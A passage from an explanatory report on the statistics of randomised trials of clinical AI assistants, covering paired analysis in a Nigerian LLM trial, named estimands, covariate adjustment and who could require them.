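where Yᵢₖ is the outcome for one of patient i's plans, and k is 1 for the assisted plan and 0 for the unassisted one. Aᵢₖ is 1 if the physician saw that plan first, and εᵢₖ is random variation. The term aᵢ stands for everything that affects both of the patient's plans equally, such as the severity of the illness, the health worker's skill and the physician's strictness. Subtracting one plan's equation from the other's gives

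Yᵢ₁ − Yᵢ₀ = β + c(Aᵢ₁ − Aᵢ₀) + random variation

and aᵢ has disappeared. The effect of assistance, β, is therefore the average difference within patients, corrected for the order of rating. Adding the patient's age or kidney function to the model would change nothing, because it is the same for both plans.

Pairing roughly halved the standard error. Physicians found an error in 64.2% of unassisted plans, and assistance changed this by an estimated −0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6. The analysis included 450 patients. With two separate groups of 450, the standard error would have been about 3.2, and a trial of that design would have needed about 3,600 patients in total to bring it down to 1.6.

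The correction for order was necessary because physicians judged whichever plan they saw first more harshly. Until 25 February, a software error always showed them the unassisted plan first, which would have made the LLM look better than it was. Abaluck and colleagues excluded those ratings and registered that decision when they discovered the error.

### What the raters and the tests found

| Outcome | Unassisted plans | Change with assistance (standard error) |
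|---|---|---|
| Physician found any error | 64.2% | −0.9 points (1.6) |
| Physician found a medicine missing | 38.3% | −2.5 points (1.2) |
| Malaria test ordered, no malaria found | 52.2% | −3.8 points (1.3) |
| Anaemia test ordered, no anaemia found | 8.2% | +5.1 points (1.2) |
| Treatment did not fit the test results | 7.4% | −0.4 points (0.4) |
| Academic physicians found any error (59 patients) | 63.4% | −15.8 points (4.4) |

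Health workers said the LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed prescriptions in 54%. The physicians who had seen the patients found little improvement, and the extra tests for anaemia and urinary infection were nearly all negative.

The academic physicians were much more favourable, but their result does not apply to all patients because Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 cases where the first physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. In these cases, the first physicians' ratings changed by only −3.6 points (standard error 4.8).

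Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics valued the LLM's advice more than the treating physicians did. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, or the treating physicians may have known which patients would follow the advice. Either way, the choice of rater made more difference than any choice of statistical method could have. This is also a reason to be cautious about the Kenyan trial, where Agweyu and colleagues relied on a panel that judged care from the notes.

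The pairing also gives a real example of non-collapsibility. The standard error for "any error" implies that the physician's verdict differed between the two plans for only about 52 patients. Assistance removed the error for about 28 of them and introduced one for about 24. An analysis conditional on the patient would use only those 52 and give an odds ratio of 24/28 = 0.86, whereas the marginal odds ratio is 0.96. Abaluck and colleagues reported a risk difference, so they did not have to choose between the two odds ratios.

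### What the Nigerian design cannot estimate

Every assisted plan was a second draft, and a health worker who rereads a plan may notice a mistake without any help, so β combines the effect of the feedback with the effect of rereading. Researchers could separate the two by having some health workers revise their plans without feedback.

The unassisted plans may also differ from those of someone who has never used the tool. Health workers knew that feedback was coming, which could have made them more or less careful. Each saw between 25 and 40 patients, and a worker seeing a thirtieth patient had already received 29 sets of advice. Anything they learned from earlier advice would improve both the unassisted and the assisted plans, so it would not show in the difference between them. The study therefore estimates the effect of one more round of feedback. It cannot estimate the effect of having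 the tool for months compared with never having it.

Pairing accounts for differences in the health workers' skill, but not in how much they benefit from the LLM. The published standard errors treat patients as independent. If the true effect varied between health workers with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error would rise from 1.6 to about 1.9 when applying the estimate to other, similar health workers.

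The benefit could plausibly vary, because it depends on recognising good advice, which the health workers as a group did not do well. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the LLM's suggestions by whether they would bring the plan closer to the physician's. By their counts, health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought it closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. A newer model might give better suggestions, but this result gives little reason to expect health workers to filter out the bad ones.

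Finally, the study cannot show whether patients would recover sooner, because nobody received treatment under either plan. Each patient can have only one course of treatment, so to measure recovery, researchers would have to treat some patients with the assistant and others without it. That comparison would again include the differences between patients that pairing removed.

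## Should adjusted, estimand-aligned analysis be a condition for accepting claims?

A rule that accepted only covariate-adjusted analyses would have achieved nothing in the Nigerian trial, where pairing each patient's two care plans had already removed the differences between patients. It would also have excluded the finding that a chatbot shortened consultations at two Chinese hospitals by more than a minute, even though the confidence interval leaves little doubt about that result. Readers of both trials would still have benefited from a named estimand, so requiring one is much more valuable than requiring adjustment.

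### Five demands

Someone who calls for "adjusted, estimand-aligned analysis" could mean any of these:

- Researchers name the estimand before the trial starts.
- They use a method that estimates it.
- They adjust for a few prognostic covariates chosen in advance.
- Beside any odds ratio, they report the absolute risk in each arm, averaged over all patients.
- Journals, regulators and buyers refuse claims from unadjusted analyses.

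Every trial should have to name its estimand in the protocol. This takes a paragraph and prevents a lot of selective reporting. The invented vancomycin trial produced four different "effects", from −5 to −18.75 percentage points, and a company that had not named its estimand could have advertised the largest. *Supporting public involvement in defining estimands* notes that without an estimand it is usually unclear exactly what a trial investigated.

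A rule should specify what an estimand must contain but leave the vocabulary open. Hernán and colleagues compare three frameworks for stating an estimand and conclude that each can help researchers ask better questions, although they criticise the ICH framework for sometimes mixing the estimand with the estimator. The simplest is PICO, which stands for population, intervention, comparator and outcome. According to *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe*, PICO does not adequately specify the summary measure or how to handle later events, so researchers who use it would have to add both. Trials that randomise clinicians need still more detail. Bi, Copas and Kahan (2026), in *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, point out that researchers must also decide how to weight clusters and how to handle events that affect a whole cluster, such as a clinic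 switching the assistant off.

An estimand is of little use if the analysis estimates something else, so an aligned method should also be a condition. This does not usually require adjustment, because the raw risk difference in an individually randomised trial already estimates the marginal effect. The exception is a trial in which staff recruit patients after learning which clinicians have the AI. Hemming and colleagues generally prefer an adjusted primary analysis for such trials. Adjustment therefore does not need a separate condition, because requiring an aligned method already includes it where it is necessary for validity.

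When adjustment serves only to improve precision, it is a good default but shouldn't be an absolute requirement, because researchers may have no useful predictor, very few clusters or a paired design. A reasonable rule could require them to adjust or explain why they didn't.

Reporting absolute risks takes little effort, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks for both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes. However, one of its examples of good reporting gives percentages and adjusted odds ratios without a risk difference. Researchers who adjust should report the risks from the adjusted analysis as well as the raw counts, because the Kenyan trial showed that the two can show effects in opposite directions.

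### Two rules and one trial

Under a minimal rule for accepting claims, researchers must name the estimand in advance, use a method that estimates it and report absolute risks. They can choose whether to adjust for covariates, provided they decide beforehand. Under a strict rule, researchers must also adjust, and every claim from an unadjusted analysis is rejected.

Suppose a company tests an assistant that recommends changes to heart failure patients' medicines when they leave hospital. It randomises 2,000 patients and counts those who die or are readmitted unexpectedly within 30 days. The protocol specifies the estimand as the marginal risk difference from offering version 1.0, regardless of what doctors do with its advice, and plans an unadjusted comparison. The strongest predictor of the outcome is a hospital admission in the previous year.

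| | Died or returned, with the assistant | Died or returned, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted in the year before | 135 of 385 (35.1%) | 166 of 415 (40.0%) |
| Not admitted | 51 of 615 (8.3%) | 58 of 585 (9.9%) |
| All patients | 186 of 1,000 (18.6%) | 224 of 1,000 (22.4%) |

The raw difference is −3.8 percentage points (confidence interval −7.3 to −0.3). But the control group has 30 more patients with an earlier admission, and nearly one trial in five would have an imbalance at least this large by chance. Standardisation gives risks of 19.0% and 21.9%, a difference of −2.9 points (−6.3 to +0.4).

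The company makes six claims:

| Claim | Analysis behind it | Minimal rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer patients die or return to hospital | Planned, unadjusted | Pass | Fail |
| The odds of death or return fall by 21% | The same, with no risks reported | Fail | Fail |
| Bad outcomes nearly halve when doctors follow the advice | Those patients against the whole control group | Fail | Fail |
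| Doctors save nine minutes per discharge (interval 8 to 10) | Planned, unadjusted | Pass | Fail |
| Doctors write better discharge plans | Planned, adjusted, rated by a panel | Pass | Pass |
| The assistant is safe | Planned, adjusted, 28 deaths in each arm | Pass | Pass |

The strict rule is useful for the claim about deaths and returns. The raw analysis is valid, but with this imbalance it probably overstates the benefit, and the strict rule would have required the company to plan the adjusted analysis instead. The rule is a needless obstacle for the claim about doctors' time, because chance could not plausibly explain a nine-minute saving with so narrow an interval, with or without adjustment.

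The strict rule would probably seldom block a claim that adjustment would overturn. When Shao and colleagues reanalysed 50 trials using linear regression with a standard set of covariates, a significant result became non-significant in only 1% of all the comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes, and a non-significant result became significant in 3%. A journal that applied the rule to finished trials would therefore probably reject sound claims more often than claims that adjustment would overturn.

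As a compromise, the company could either adjust its analysis or explain why it didn't, but it would have to publish outcome counts by arm at each level of the strongest covariate. Any reader could then do the standardisation above on a calculator.

The safety claim satisfies both rules, although the interval for deaths includes an increase of about 14 per 1,000 patients. Rejecting that claim requires a non-inferiority margin, which neither an estimand nor adjustment provides. The claim about discharge plans also satisfies both rules, and accepting it is fair as long as nobody presents it as a benefit to patients.

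### What a requirement would gain

The main benefit of this condition is that readers would know what a trial had estimated. Patients could also have a say in the question beforehand, and *Supporting public involvement in defining estimands* explains the five attributes of an estimand in plain language for that purpose. Drug researchers have adopted the ICH addendum, but Heinrich and colleagues describe it as underused in trials of internet-based treatments. The published AI trials discussed earlier suggest that it is used no more widely in trials of clinical software.

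With adjustment, trials could answer the same question with fewer participants, but only modestly fewer. Adjustment reduced the variance in the heart failure trial by 12%, as much as enrolling about 270 more patients would have. In a trial of 100 people, the median size in the review of generative AI trials, the median reductions found by Shao and colleagues would be equivalent to adding between 5 and 15 participants, which would help but would not make such a trial convincing.

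A requirement would also settle in advance what to do about chance imbalance. Without one, the heart failure company could have waited to see which group had the sicker patients and then decided whether to adjust. Planning either an adjusted or an unadjusted analysis in advance prevents this, but only the adjusted analysis also corrects for the imbalance.

The requirement would make tools easier to compare only if it covered the estimand. Requiring adjustment alone could make comparison harder, because more trials would report conditional odds ratios, each based on its own set of covariates. Marginal risks are easier to compare, although the trials would still need to measure the same outcome in similar patients.

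### The objections

The best argument against rejecting unadjusted claims is that a randomised comparison is valid without adjustment. But validity describes what happens over many repetitions of a trial, and readers have the results of only one. If they can see that the control group was sicker at baseline, they have good reason to prefer the adjusted estimate, though not to dismiss the unadjusted one as worthless.

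The FDA accepts unadjusted primary analyses in drug trials, so it would also seem odd to require adjustment in trials of software. But drug companies can discuss their plans with FDA reviewers, who give priority to the analysis specified in advance. Many AI trials have no such reviewer, which justifies a written rule that researchers commit to an analysis in advance, whether adjusted or not.

Critics worry that adjustment gives analysts more room to choose a favourable result, and they are right if analysts choose the covariates after seeing the data. To guard against this, Hemming and colleagues suggest that investigators ask at the design stage which covariates would worry them if the groups were unbalanced, and commit to adjusting for those.

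Analysts still have some freedom, because they can code a covariate or handle missing values in several ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original study, but only 34% came close to its numerical estimate. Researchers should therefore publish their analysis code along with the plan.

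The objection that adjustment gains little is correct for rare outcomes and for trials with few clusters. A trial of 12 clinics that adjusted for five clinic characteristics would have only five degrees of freedom left. Hemming and colleagues add that nobody has established whether their advice about adjusting for randomisation factors holds for time-to-event outcomes or counts. These limits are a strong reason to allow exceptions.

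The burden on small teams, and on teams in low-income countries, depends on what the condition requires. Any team that can write a protocol can name an estimand. Linear regression is available in free software, and it returned a result in all 574 comparisons Shao and colleagues made. Recording good baseline data is harder in a clinic with paper notes, but age, sex and a few vital signs may be enough. Adjustment also matters more to a team that can't afford to recruit extra patients. The greater risk is that a journal would require a sophisticated method when a simple one is enough, so any rule should state that simple regression is acceptable.

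A more serious objection is that other faults do more damage. Many AI trials use written cases instead of patients, or measure a step in care instead of patients' health, and fewer than a quarter of the generative AI reports gave full details of the software version. Adjustment fixes none of these faults, but a well-specified estimand helps somewhat, because researchers who have to describe the population and treatment as "doctors answering six written cases with GPT-4" will find it harder to claim that the tool helps patients. If a journal can enforce only one requirement, it should be a well-specified estimand.

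Finally, developers may replace a model before its trial ends. This limits what any trial can show, but it is a weak argument against requiring adjusted, estimand-aligned analysis, because adjustment takes no extra time and may shorten recruitment slightly. A company could also reuse the estimand and covariates when it tests the next version, which would make the two results easier to compare.

### A framework of 33 guidelines

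The most detailed proposal for trials of AI is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026). It covers trials in any field that randomly give people access to AI and measure the effect on them. Its 33 guidelines include registering the protocol, tracking use of the AI, interviewing participants and reporting harms such as loss of skill.

It contains surprisingly little about estimands. The glossary defines the term and describes the lack of a prespecified estimand as one of the most consequential sources of flexibility for researchers. It then refers readers to the first guideline, which concerns P values and does not mention estimands. None of the guidelines includes a request for an estimand by name.

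Several of the framework's recommendations cover parts of an estimand. Researchers should define the population, choose one primary outcome and make the effect of assignment their main analysis, with the effect among people who used the AI as a check. The framework also has a template for claims, with blanks for the population, the AI, the comparison, the outcome, the period and the size of the effect. A company that filled it in honestly would state most of its estimand, but the template has no blank for whether an odds ratio is marginal or conditional.

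The framework recommends measuring participants' performance before randomisation, using it as a covariate, and checking whether the result changes under different adjustments. It does not require an adjusted primary analysis, so the heart failure company's raw comparison would be acceptable.

The framework is much stricter about significance, setting a threshold of P < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for a new claim about what AI causes. It does this because early studies set precedents in a young field where researchers have many ways to analyse their data. Looser thresholds may apply to direct replications and to preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

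At 80% power, the stricter threshold would require about 70% more patients, far more than adjustment saves. To detect a fall from 22% to 19% in the heart failure trial, the company would need about 5,700 patients at the usual threshold and 9,600 at the stricter one. Adjustment would save about 700 of the 5,700. The actual trial had P values of about 0.04 without adjustment and 0.08 with it, so neither result would meet the stricter threshold. The trial also had exactly 1,000 patients per arm, one too few in each arm to qualify for the exception.

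It is unclear how the exception would work when researchers randomise clinicians. The Kenyan trial had more than 4,600 patients per arm but only about 50 clinical officers, and the risk of chance imbalance between the groups depends more on the number of officers than on the number of patients.

A lower P-value threshold reduces false positives but doesn't make the outcomes more meaningful. Judging by the published intervals, all three of the Kenyan panel's ratings of notes would easily meet it, as would the Nigerian trial's increase in anaemia tests for patients without anaemia. The Nigerian trial's reduction in missing medicines would not (P = 0.04). A hospital would learn more from a confidence interval and a clear statement of the outcome than from either threshold.

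The framework presents its guidelines as too interdependent for partial adoption to work well. That is a fair point about registration, which offers little protection if researchers don't report every outcome. But a named estimand is useful even if nobody interviews the participants, and a small clinic is more likely to meet five demands than 33. The framework also acknowledges that nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and it calls for expert review and pilot testing before they are used to inform policy. It would be premature to make the whole framework a condition for accepting claims.

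### Who could impose a condition?

| Who | When they could act | What they could withhold | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Before the tool reaches the market | Permission to sell it | Tools outside device law, and devices that need no trial |
| Funders | Before the trial starts | Money | Trials that companies pay for themselves |
| Journals | Usually after the trial ends | Publication | Claims in advertisements and press releases |
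| Hospital buyers | Before they sign a contract | The sale | Tools that clinicians adopt on their own |

Regulators have the most power but are the least likely to use it soon, since the FDA does not require adjustment even for drugs. A rule about how to analyse trials would also have no effect on the many companies that don't have to run them.

Journals reach more trials, but their influence is uncertain. CONSORT is not meant for judging quality, and its developers did not agree to require estimands. The developers cite evidence that trial reports are better in journals that endorse the guidelines, but *Complete reporting of clinical trials requires more than journal articles* calls the evidence limited. It also notes that some items are easy to check, such as the number of patients assigned to each arm, while for others it is unclear what counts as complete. A journal that wanted to enforce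 estimands would do better to provide a separate box for each of the five attributes than to ask for a general description of the estimand.

Firm requirements may work better than endorsement. The 33-guideline framework cites a 2026 study in which journals that required data sharing published more reproducible results, although those journals may differ in other ways. Timing is a harder problem for journals. Editors can ask for another analysis after a trial is finished, but they can make researchers name an estimand in advance only if they review the protocol before the trial begins.

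Funders can act at the right time, before a trial starts. They could withhold a grant until the protocol names an estimand and an analysis method aligned with it. They could also pay for a statistician if the team has none, which would answer much of the objection about burden. But they cannot impose these conditions on a company that tests its own product with its own money.

Hospitals and insurers could influence those companies, because the companies need them as customers. Many health systems rely on health technology assessment, in which an agency advises on whether a product is worth its price. *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* reports that estimands are not yet part of these assessments, which still start from PICO. Agencies could begin by adding the two estimand attributes that PICO lacks to their standard questions.

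A single hospital has less bargaining power, but it doesn't need to ask for much. For the heart failure assistant, it could request the version number, the estimand and the trial's counts for patients with and without a hospital admission in the previous year. If 60% of its own patients had been admitted in the previous year, compared with 40% in the trial, it could expect about 3.6 fewer deaths or returns per 100 patients instead of 2.9, provided the assistant worked as well for each group as it did in the trial. If the company refused to supply those counts, the hospital would have a good reason not to buy.
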